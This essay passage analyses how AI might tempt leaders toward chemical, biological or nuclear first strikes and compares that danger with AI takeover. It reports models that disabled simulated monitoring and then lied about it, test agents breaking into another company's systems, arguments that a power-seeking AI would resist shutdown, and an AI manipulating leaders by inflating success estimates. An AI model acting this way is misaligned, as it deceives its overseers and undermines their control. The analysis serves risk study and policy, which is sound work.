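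The earlier rule is the special case in which $r = 1-p$, so that every failure brings retaliation and no success does.

Suppose $W$ is still 10, $L$ is 1000 and $S$ is 0, and the leader is certain that gas will win the battle. He should still attack only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%. Now suppose the victim cannot retaliate and the worst the leader expects is sanctions worth −5 to him. Even if he is certain to face them, with a 60% chance of winning the battle his average result is 6 − 5 = +1. Saddam's position in the 1980s was closer to this second case. These values are illustrative, but they show why a successful gas attack on a weak country is poor evidence about what a leader would do to a nuclear power.

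An attacker may want something other than a battlefield gain, such as to terrorise a town into surrender or to kill as many people as possible. He may also want to harm an enemy without being identified, in which case success depends on a low chance of being caught and punished ($r$). If $L$ is 100 and the attack has a 60% chance of working, it looks worthwhile only when $r$ is below 6%.

Poisonings by intelligence services fit this last aim. A 2018 attack in Salisbury with the nerve agent Novichok targeted the former spy Sergei Skripal and also led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Russia denied carrying it out. Cross and Carus expect future use of biological weapons to be mostly assassination, sabotage and covert attacks on crops or livestock. A biological attack can look like a natural outbreak, so deniability is one of the few advantages biological weapons have over explosives.

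Chemical weapons could still give limited support to a disarming strike. For example, gas on an airfield can slow the crews who load and launch bombers, but it cannot reach the crew of a submerged submarine.

#### The fear of someone else's programme

Mistaken fears about biological weapons have influenced important decisions. The United States began a biological weapons programme in the Second World War partly because of incorrect intelligence reports that Germany had one. In 2003 the American government used an Iraqi defector's story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist, to help justify invading Iraq. The invasion was a preventive war fought with conventional forces, so a state can start a war over biological weapons even if neither side uses any.

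Such fears don't always lead other states to arm. Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States of running secret biological weapons programmes, but Cross and Carus found no evidence that these accusations have prompted any country to start its own.

### Threats of retaliation

Most states have given up the right to respond to a chemical or biological attack with the same weapons, so they have to threaten something else, and some threaten nuclear retaliation. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to any weapon of mass destruction used against it or its allies. India has kept the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack since 2003. In 2010 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their non-proliferation commitments, even after a chemical or biological attack, but reserved the right to reconsider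 if biological weapons became more dangerous.

The 1991 Gulf War is the usual example of a threat of retaliation preventing chemical or biological attack. President Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter of the "strongest possible response" if he used these weapons, and Saddam did not use them. But the letter also warned him not to destroy Kuwait's oil installations, and his troops set fire to hundreds of wells. Bush had also privately decided against using nuclear weapons. Saddam may have held back because he feared nuclear retaliation or losing power in Baghdad, or because his weapons would have done little harm to well-protected troops.

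A threat to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons is hard to believe when the attack is small. Few people would expect a government to destroy a city because a drone had dropped tear gas in a trench. If the attack happens anyway, the state that made the threat must either carry it out or make its later threats less believable.

Conventional retaliation is more believable but has a mixed record. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase after Khan Shaykhun, but the Douma attack followed a year later. After the Salisbury poisoning, at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, also writing in Paxton's collection, discusses sanctions, cyberattacks and prosecution of the individuals responsible. Germany, France and Sweden have opened cases over Syria's chemical attacks. Muldowney acknowledges that sanctions have a mixed record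 and that all these measures take time.

Every kind of punishment also requires attribution, or establishing who carried out the attack. The United Nations secretary-general can order an investigation if a member state requests one, but as of 2024 nobody had used this power for a biological attack. Even if investigators identify the attacker, punishment may not follow. Russia blocked the renewal of the body that investigated responsibility for chemical attacks in Syria and repeatedly vetoed Security Council action against Assad.

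Deterrence by denial works better against chemical weapons than biological ones. An army can give every soldier a mask, but a country would need to detect an unfamiliar disease quickly, develop a treatment and persuade the public to accept it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the COVID-19 pandemic showed the United States was far from able to do this. She thinks claiming to be ready could even encourage an attacker who knew the defences were weak, or lead a rival to mistake defensive research for a weapons programme.

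## Could AI make a chemical or biological attack look likely to succeed?

A leader thinking about a chemical or biological attack has to believe that his weapon works, that it will reach its target, that it won't harm his own side, that nobody will establish who did it, and that the attack will get him what he wants. States have mostly held back because at least one of these looked doubtful. AI could make each one look more or less likely.

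### Five things that have to go right

The overall chance of success is the product of five chances, where each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The table uses illustrative values and leaves out the political aim for now.

| | Weapon works | Reaches target | Own side safe | Attacker not identified | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
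| Perfect weapon | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| Better protection | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Better concealment | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Better protection and concealment | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% |

Perfecting the weapon hardly helps this state, because the weapon is already its strongest point. Raising protection or concealment from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the total. AI that helps with either could therefore matter more to such a state than AI that helps make the weapon.

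But few states have started from such a strong position, and most past biological programmes never produced an effective weapon. If the weapon had only a 30% chance of working, the attack's overall chance of success would be about 5%, and raising that 30% to 90% would triple it. Help with the weapon matters most to a state that has scientists but no mature programme.

The steps can also work against each other. A government that vaccinated its whole population against a rare disease shortly before an outbreak abroad would look very suspicious. If raising protection to 0.9 cut the chance of staying hidden from 0.5 to 0.3, the overall chance of success would be 17%, and nearly all the gain would disappear.

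Some attackers can skip a step. Saddam Hussein, for example, had little need to hide his use of gas against Iran, and attackers who use gas far from home do not endanger their own cities.

None of the totals in the table reaches the 99.0% chance that the leader in the base case needs to justify an attack. If victory is worth 10 and waiting brings no loss, a 28% chance justifies an attack only when the loss from failure is less than 4. At 51%, that loss must be less than about 10. Chances like these could tempt a leader to attack a weak victim or commit a small act of sabotage, but not to attack a nuclear power that would retaliate in full.

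### Does AI help make the weapon?

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for medicines, showed that software meant to avoid toxic molecules could instead propose tens of thousands of them within hours. The researchers made none of these molecules, so the experiment did not show whether anyone could turn the proposals into a weapon.

#### Tests on novices

Most public tests since then have measured how much AI helps people with little training, an effect called "uplift". In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks to work alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus. A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the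 core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI tended to get further through tasks they never finished, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

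AI makes a much larger difference to work done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four test sets with expert scores, the novices with AI beat experts without it. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. AI can evidently give good answers about laboratory work much more easily than it can enable a beginner to do that work.

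Neither study reveals much about states, which already employ experts, own laboratories and can pay for years of failed attempts. How much AI helps experts is harder to measure, and the most detailed public evidence comes from a company's tests of its own models.

#### Tests with experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a safety report on what was then the company's most capable model, describes several exercises with trained scientists. In the most striking one, a defensive exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams included a plant disease specialist and three had only generalists, yet two of the generalist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40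 to 95 working days without AI.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so this would mean AI made the work 20 to 48 times faster. But no team worked without AI, so the comparison depends on the graders' guess. Nobody tried the plans on a real plant, and six teams are too few to show that AI generally makes specialists unnecessary.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. It still placed the model below its higher danger threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise need. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September 2026 it also placed the newer Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

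An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that conclusion reasonable on the public evidence. Its main criticism was that the judgement depended on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had also not disclosed any independent check of this part of its work.

A model below the threshold may still be useful to a state. The threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic has since changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A state that already has the experts needs AI that speeds up their work rather than replaces them, and Anthropic thinks its models may well speed it up.

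#### What specialists expect

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It put about 150 questions to experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, most of them from the United States and its allies. Between 29 and 53 people answered each main question on biological weapons, and 17 to 34 answered each one on chemical weapons. The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it helps people who already have skills and money more than it helps beginners.

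The survey's respondents expected AI to help most with early research and planning, and much less with turning a design into a dependable weapon. AI learns from data, and little public data exists on that later work, which also depends on practical skill gained on the job. AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same institutions, so even a rich state might struggle to combine their expertise. The survey predates the models of 2026, so its answers about research may already be out of date. Its answers about practical work are probably less dated, although more capable laboratory robots could change that.

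Bajema and Zarka add that weapons programmes rarely innovate without a reason. A state that already has a nerve agent has little need for AI to design another, since its existing one is deadly enough.

#### Access

Company safeguards constrain a state less than they constrain an individual. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that filters send risky biology questions to a less capable model. But the company acknowledges in its system card that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example by stealing the model, though it did not think such states were making this a priority. An advanced state could also train its own models on secret data from its old programmes, which no company's product has been trained on.

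There are signs that trained scientists have tried to use commercial models for worrying work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity. According to KEYT, an American television station, the company described the people in its case studies as working scientists, but could not be sure that they intended harm and named no countries. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He may have had good grounds, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the scientists were developing weapons or that a state sponsored them.

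AI therefore probably saves a state's scientists time. No public evidence shows that AI has enabled any state to make a usable weapon that it could not have made before.

### Keeping one's own side safe

A leader who believed he had a secret vaccine would lose one of the main restraints on using a contagious disease. He would also know which disease was coming and could prepare for years, while his victim would first have to identify it.

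AI might help to design such a vaccine, but design is not usually the slow part. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. A dictator could hardly run a trial of that size in secret, and if he skipped it, he would be relying on a vaccine untested against the disease in a large population.

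Even a good vaccine would protect only the people who received it. A leader might settle for protecting his army and government, but a pandemic could still wreck his economy and infect his allies. Germs can also change as they spread, so a vaccine that worked on the first day might work less well six months later. Cross and Carus think COVID-19 has probably made states warier of releasing a contagious disease.

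Protection is easier when the weapon does not spread from person to person. Soldiers already have masks and suits against gas, and AI adds little to them. Better wind and weather forecasts might make a commander less afraid of gas drifting back over his own troops, although forecasts can still be wrong. Better protection would change a leader's calculation most for contagious diseases, but that is also where AI's ability to improve protection is least proven.

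### Staying hidden

Concealment has two parts, since a state must hide its programme before an attack and its responsibility afterwards.

AI could help hide a programme by reducing the number of people it needs. If each person who knows about a programme has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that 100 people all keep the secret is only 37%. For 20 people it is 82%. But past programmes failed partly because their teams were small and isolated, and AI would have to make up for the colleagues those teams could not consult. Asking a commercial model for help also creates a new risk of exposure, because the company may be watching for such questions. A state with its own model avoids that risk.

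When an outbreak occurs, investigators have to decide whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, and then who caused it. AI can help them compare the germ with known strains and find unusual patterns in health records. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that software trained to recognize abnormal patterns can also help an attacker make an attack look normal, and that false health data could disguise where an outbreak began. They argue that this is possible but don't measure how often investigators or attackers would succeed.

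Nobody seems to have published good measurements of how much AI improves attribution. There is still reason to think an attacker can't count on staying hidden. Besides biological evidence, investigators may have intercepted messages, travel records or a defector. AI can search these sources faster too, and the attacker does not know which of them the victim has.

Governments also don't need courtroom proof before they act, as Russia found after the Salisbury poisoning. A leader may therefore be punished even if he is right that nobody could prove his guilt.

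### Better defences

AI can help the victim as well as the attacker, for example by detecting a disease earlier. If cases of a contagious disease double every week, a health service that notices it three weeks earlier starts its response when there are an eighth as many cases. Even if the disease does not spread between people, earlier detection can give doctors time to treat those who have been exposed but are not yet ill.

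Public health systems don't yet work this well. Researchers at the Belfer Center say outbreak detection is too reactive, because authorities often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. AI could search hospital records, laboratory results and sewage samples for early signs, but it would have the same false-alarm problem as submarine detection. If a system checked 10,000 districts every day and one check in 100 raised a false alarm, health officials would get 100 false alarms a day and would soon start to ignore its alarms.

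Better defences lower two of the probabilities that are multiplied together. Suppose faster detection and treatment reduce the chance that the attack reaches enough people from 0.7 to 0.4, and better attribution reduces the attacker's chance of staying hidden from 0.5 to 0.3. The overall chance of success falls from 16% to about 5%. Even if AI also raises the chance that the attacker can protect itself to 0.9, the overall chance is only about 10%, still below the original 16%.

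Real progress may not be so even. An attacker needs only one team to succeed, while a defender has to improve thousands of hospitals and laboratories, many of them short of money. Even the country with the best AI may respond poorly to an outbreak if its people distrust the government. But medicine is an enormous industry with an interest in finding diseases early and treating them, and far more people work on it than on biological weapons. That investment should favour defence in the long run, though it may not in the next few years if AI speeds up research before health services have learned to use it.

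Chemical attacks leave less time to respond. AI may help alarms distinguish a dangerous gas from diesel fumes, but soldiers still need masks within reach.

### Getting something out of the attack

An attack can succeed at the first four steps and still fail to achieve the leader's political aim. If the leader puts the chance of achieving that aim at 50%, the 16% in the table falls to 8%, and the 51% falls to 26%.

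Hiding who is behind an attack often makes its aim harder to achieve. A leader who wants to force a rival to withdraw from a border province has to reveal that he is behind the attack, or the rival won't know whose demand to meet. Anonymity is more useful for narrower aims, such as weakening an army before a war or damaging an economy.

AI might make these narrower aims look more achievable. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's survey agreed overwhelmingly that AI-generated disinformation could make an attack more harmful, for instance by confusing the public about what to do. A small attack combined with many false reports could cause far more fear than the number of victims would justify. A government might even use false reports instead of a weapon, because they can frighten a rival's population on their own.

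But causing panic is an unreliable way to get a particular result, because a frightened public may demand either peace or revenge. AI has much less data on how a country responds to a deliberate epidemic than on what its people buy.

### Could suspicion restart old programmes?

The United States started its biological weapons programme partly out of a mistaken fear of Germany's programme. AI could encourage this kind of mistake, because the signs that would worry an intelligence service are mostly signs of ordinary medical research.

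Of the steps a successful attack requires, the most worrying preparation is the ability to protect one's own population, which any responsible government also wants. How alarming a vaccine programme looks therefore depends on how common analysts think such programmes are among states with no offensive programme. Suppose analysts see a 5% chance that a rival has an offensive programme, then learn that it is using AI to develop vaccines against several dangerous diseases. If 90% of states with an offensive programme would do this, and so would 60% of states without one, the chance rises only to about 7%. If the analysts wrongly assume that just 10% of states without one would do it, they put the chance at 32%.

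DiEuliis and colleagues think a state could use fabricated or distorted health data to accuse a rival of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the accusation could cause a crisis or be used to justify military action. Because the convention has no inspectors, it gives the accused state no quick way to clear its name.

Cross and Carus doubt that fear of this kind will lead to an arms race. They think analysts who predict one give too much weight to what technology makes possible and too little to whether states want the weapon. A frightened state can also improve its medical defences, or rely on conventional or nuclear retaliation, instead of building a weapon that its own generals consider nearly useless.

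Cross and Carus found that influential scientists had often talked governments into starting weapons programmes. In Canada, one of them was Frederick Banting, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin. These scientists seldom had a clear military purpose in mind, and some programmes began before anyone had looked for one. A scientist with an impressive AI simulation and a report about a rival's laboratory might be just as persuasive. He would only have to show that his country could not risk being without the weapon, even if its usefulness was unproven.

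A first step might be small and look defensive, such as a secret team that studies what a rival could make. If the rival discovered the team, it would have more reason for suspicion. Two states could end up with active weapons programmes this way, even if neither had planned to use the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes, so each state could believe for some time that it was complying with it.

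Suspicion could also lower the value of waiting, $S$, in a crisis. A leader who thought his enemy was about to release a disease might attack the suspected laboratories with aircraft or missiles. The biological weapon might not exist, and if the enemy had nuclear weapons, he would risk retaliation far worse than the attack he feared.

### The weapon nobody has tested

A secret programme cannot test its weapon the way an army tests a missile, because large outdoor trials are hard to hide and no trial can include an enemy's doctors, police and intelligence services. Bajema and Zarka warn against treating simulation as a way round this problem, because living things and chemicals often behave differently in reality than in a model.

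Small errors at each step compound. If a leader's staff give each of the first four steps a 90% chance of success, multiplying them gives a 66% chance that all four succeed. If the true figure for each is 70%, the combined chance is 24%. No single estimate looks absurd, but the leader thinks the attack will probably work when it will probably fail.

Current AI seems prone to this mistake. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to accept the user's framing, gave overly optimistic timelines, and missed how errors compound over a long programme. In the chemical exercises it gave figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them, so users had to work them out again to know which to trust. Anthropic could not check by experiment whether the biological designs from its tests would work, and a secret programme that relied on simulation would have the same problem.

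A state's experts can catch many of these mistakes, but in a dictatorship they may be too afraid to correct the computer's figure. People who have not used a tool may also expect too much from it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. A leader who hears about AI only from enthusiastic advisers is more like the novices without it.

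An attack that does little damage can still bring full retaliation. If the weapon fails but investigators trace it to the leader who ordered its use, he has gained nothing and may face sanctions, air strikes or worse. He might also try again with something stronger, since the political damage is already done.

It would be worse for a leader to overrate his own side's protection. A leader who is too optimistic about an ordinary weapon loses a battle. But if he released a contagious disease and his vaccine worked in 60% of people instead of the promised 95%, 40% of those he had vaccinated would be unprotected instead of 5%. Most of the world would have had no vaccine at all.

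## How do these dangers differ from AI taking control?

In nearly every route to a first strike described so far, a person gives the order. The best-known warnings about AI concern a different danger, that of AI systems gaining control against people's wishes. People easily confuse the two because either could end in a nuclear or biological catastrophe.

### The case for worrying about a takeover

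In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument into six steps and estimated the percentage chance that each comes true by 2070 if the earlier ones do.

1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at skills that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that makes plans with an understanding of how power works (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
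3. Building such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

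Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10% by May 2022. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, so it is much less informative than the argument about each step.

The argument depends heavily on the idea that power helps with almost any aim. An AI cannot finish a task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it isn't conscious, doesn't hate people and was never given a wish to survive. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

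Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more certain of disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose its aims precisely. In their view, an AI much more intelligent than people would pursue aims nobody intended and kill everyone in the process, for example by taking the resources people need to live. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they compare the situation to that of a novice playing a chess champion, who can't predict the champion's moves but can predict the result.

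The chess comparison holds only if the AI's advantage is as large in the real world as in chess, since running experiments and building factories takes time. Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures and learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems would apply to one that could overpower humanity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, records wide disagreement about how likely AI is to take control. According to the report, for this to happen AI must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. But AI systems still failed at long tasks, and the report concluded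 that they could not yet cause a loss of control.

The International report's evidence stopped in December 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules for reward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still judged current abilities insufficient for AI to take control, but it based this judgment on the International report. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available tests and found only weak evidence of the danger. It attributed this to the tests being immature and warned against concluding that the risk was low.

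### The two dangers compared

| | AI-driven first strike | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A leader, or officers with his authority | AI systems |
| Must the AI have its own aims? | No | Yes, in the usual account |
| How capable must it be? | Good at one military task, or merely feared | Beyond any current system |
| How does the harm arise? | An attack, and often retaliation | AI systems gain power and keep it |
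| What warning is there? | A political crisis, but perhaps only minutes before the attack | Smaller failures, unless the AI hides its aims |
| How bad is the worst case? | Billions dead, but probably survivors who could rebuild | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| What would help? | Weapons that survive attack, more time to decide, diplomacy | Alignment, oversight, limits on AI development |

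AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) supports the claim in the first row of the table. It argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of his life. It also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

According to the commentary, AI will probably make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly by giving them less time to decide. Gliding missiles that use AI to steer around sensors and defences could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to under ten, though missiles from a nearby submarine can already leave that little time. The argument also assumes that a leader would not follow a machine's advice against his own judgement, but software may already have shaped that judgement.

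The dangers differ even more in how capable the AI must be. A program that recognizes launchers in satellite pictures doesn't need to plan or understand people, and a frightened rival may react to it even if it doesn't work. To take control, AI would have to hide its behaviour, carry out long plans and resist attempts to regain control, in the real world and against opponents trying to stop it.

The boundary is less clear if people give up control gradually, which the Singapore Consensus also counts as loss of control. Suppose a government relied on AI for warnings, targets and advice until none of its officials could check the results. Its leader would still give every order but would have little control over the information behind it. This could happen even if the AI had no aims.

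The warning signs also differ. Carlsmith expects smaller failures before any takeover, although an AI might behave well until seizing power was worth the risk. Intelligence services have long watched for preparations for war, such as submarines leaving port in unusual numbers, but they may see no sign that a rival has installed better software.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article for the website Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued for adding structural risk to the two usual categories of AI danger, misuse and accidents. Misuse means somebody uses AI to do harm, and an accident means AI behaves in a way its makers didn't intend. Structural risk means AI changes people's situation in a way that makes harm more likely, even if nobody is malicious and every system works as designed.

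An expansionist leader who uses AI to find and destroy a neighbour's missiles is misusing it, and so is a government that uses AI to develop a disease and hide who released it. It is an accident when a warning program mistakes sunlight for a missile launch, or a planning tool reports a 60% chance of success as 99.5%. The structural dangers start with fear of a rival's AI, which can lead a state to adopt launch on warning, restart an old biological weapons programme or even consider preventive war.

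Some routes to a first strike combine several of these dangers. A leader who automates a nuclear threat to protect an invasion is misusing the technology, and a faulty sensor could then cause an accidental launch. A state might also adopt launch on warning because it fears a rival's targeting software, and then fire because of a false alarm. Investigators would probably blame the sensor that raised the alarm. Repairing it would remove the immediate cause but not the fear that had put the missiles on alert.

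Most accounts of AI takeover centre on an accident, since nobody intends the AI to seize power. They often also include a structural cause, such as competition that pushes developers to neglect safety.

The International AI Safety Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its sections on systemic risks cover jobs and personal autonomy, and it has no section on nuclear war. A government that worked through this list could still overlook the danger that a rival might strike first because it fears an AI system that is working as intended.

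### Why solving alignment is not enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define alignment roughly as AI acting as its users or designers intend. If the user is a national leader who intends to disarm a neighbouring state, an AI aligned in this sense helps the leader do it.

Suppose one state uses an aligned AI system to study satellite pictures. The system hides nothing, makes few mistakes and stops when told to. As it finds more of a rival's launchers, a disarming strike becomes more likely to work, and an aggressive leader may decide the odds are good enough to attack.

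A more cautious leader of the stronger state would still hold back, but his rival can't tell how cautious he is and may put launchers on alert, which gives the stronger state something to fear too. Throughout this escalation, the AI has done exactly what its users asked.

Honest and well-calibrated systems would still remove part of the danger. A system is well calibrated if events it rates 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Its forecasts could stop a leader who overrates his chances, but not one whose chances really are good enough for him. They also would not reassure a rival, who cannot check the forecasts the system's owner receives.

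Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that current safety methods cannot guarantee that advanced models in military use will reduce risks once the interaction between rival states is taken into account. A developer can test whether a model obeys its own commanders, but can't test how the rival government will behave.

Alignment could also mean, more ambitiously, that an AI cares about everyone and refuses to help plan an aggressive war. This would address much of the misuse. But governments choose which systems they use, and Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. Generals would probably look for different planning software if theirs refused an order.

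Making AI less likely to take control can also make it easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to someone who intends harm. They think this tradeoff is avoidable in principle, but that avoiding it also requires good governance.

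### Where the dangers meet

A misaligned AI might start a war by influencing the people who can order one. Carlsmith lists sowing conflict and influencing dictators as ways a power-seeking AI could weaken human resistance. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI could send its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Aggressive leaders would be the obvious ones to approach with such an offer.

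The AI might only need to inflate its estimate of success slightly, without changing what such a leader wanted. His staff would have trouble telling this from an ordinary software error. Nobody has shown that AI can persuade a government to go to war, but influencing a leader this way would require far less than control of the missiles.

An AI that sought power might also be hard to deter. Carlsmith notes that it may lack the "return address" that mutually assured destruction requires, because it might have no cities to threaten and could keep copies of itself elsewhere. This would make $L$ small in the decision rule. If the AI would gain 10 from victory and lose 10 from failure, its threshold would be 50%. If it also expected to lose 10 by waiting because people planned to shut it down, the threshold would fall to zero.

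Rendall and colleagues describe the resulting danger as mutual. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect to be shut down, so both would have reason to move first even if both preferred to cooperate. Schelling's householder and burglar face the same problem, though here one party is a machine. The comparison assumes that the AI has stable aims and weighs its chances, and this assumption is one of the main points on which believers in takeover and sceptics disagree.

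A human ruler could also use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out this risk because it covers only AI that seeks power in ways people did not intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list domination by humans using AI as a separate catastrophic risk. With a decisive AI lead, such a ruler might disarm other states, then use AI for the surveillance and policing that once required many loyal people. Most of humanity could lose their freedom for as long as they would under an AI takeover, even though the AI never disobeyed.

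An AI race raises both risks. According to Rendall and colleagues, it leaves less time for alignment research and makes rivals less willing to share what they learn, and it also makes each side more afraid of falling behind. They add that apparent success in aligning AI could make people complacent, just as they think the long absence of nuclear war has made people complacent about deterrence.

Some proposals to prevent a takeover could make war more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead, partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want an international ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would enforce with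 strikes on illegal data centres if necessary, even against a nuclear-armed state.

### Which danger deserves priority?

The usual argument for prioritizing AI takeover is that it could be total and permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction, but people could never recover from it, whereas the survivors of even a terrible nuclear war could probably rebuild.

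RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) supports part of this argument. It examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. It found nuclear extinction unlikely even if every warhead were used, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. It could not rule out the other two. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 people alive, so an AI intent on human extinction would have to find the survivors or attack them in another way.

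The same study gives reasons to doubt that AI would succeed in causing human extinction. An AI would need to have that objective, control important physical systems, win human help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The process would also take long enough for people to notice and respond. But even a war that killed half of humanity would fall short of extinction, and so would a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless.

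Comparing these dangers means weighing the size of the worst outcome against its probability. If AI adds one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people, it adds 20 million expected deaths. A takeover that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were 0.25%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% is 20 times higher, although it covers permanent loss of power and not only death. Anyone who accepts a figure close to his has a strong reason to put takeover first, and counting future generations makes that reason much stronger. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 would reach the opposite conclusion if they counted only people alive today.

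Nobody has measured the probability of either war or an AI takeover. The argument for giving war more attention is that weaker AI could help cause it, so it could come sooner. Nuclear weapons already exist, and so does software that searches satellite pictures, finds flaws in networks and gives confident advice. A leader using today's tools could misjudge an attack. The argument is less clear for biological attack, because even expert programmes have struggled to produce a usable weapon. But AI that speeds up their work would still be far less capable than a takeover requires.

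Which danger is more urgent to work on depends on how much an extra year of work would reduce each risk, and there is little evidence on that for either. The danger that comes first isn't necessarily the more urgent one, because alignment may need decades of research before anyone depends on it. The two problems also need mostly different people. An engineer who studies how models acquire aims can't easily switch to protecting submarine communications, and a diplomat who negotiates about missile alerts isn't taking time away from alignment research.

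Doubting one danger is also a poor reason to dismiss the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that takeover, deliberate misuse and preventive war rest on substantially different assumptions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can reject the first step of Carlsmith's argument and still believe that a nervous government will overestimate its rival's software.

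## What could reduce the temptation to strike first?

A leader strikes first when he thinks the chance of success is above his strike threshold. Better defences lower the true chance of success, and honest analysis can correct an estimate that is too high. Reassurance raises the threshold by making it more attractive to wait. Governments can do much of this alone. Their agreements with rivals have so far dealt mainly with who gives the order to launch.

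### Making an attack less likely to work

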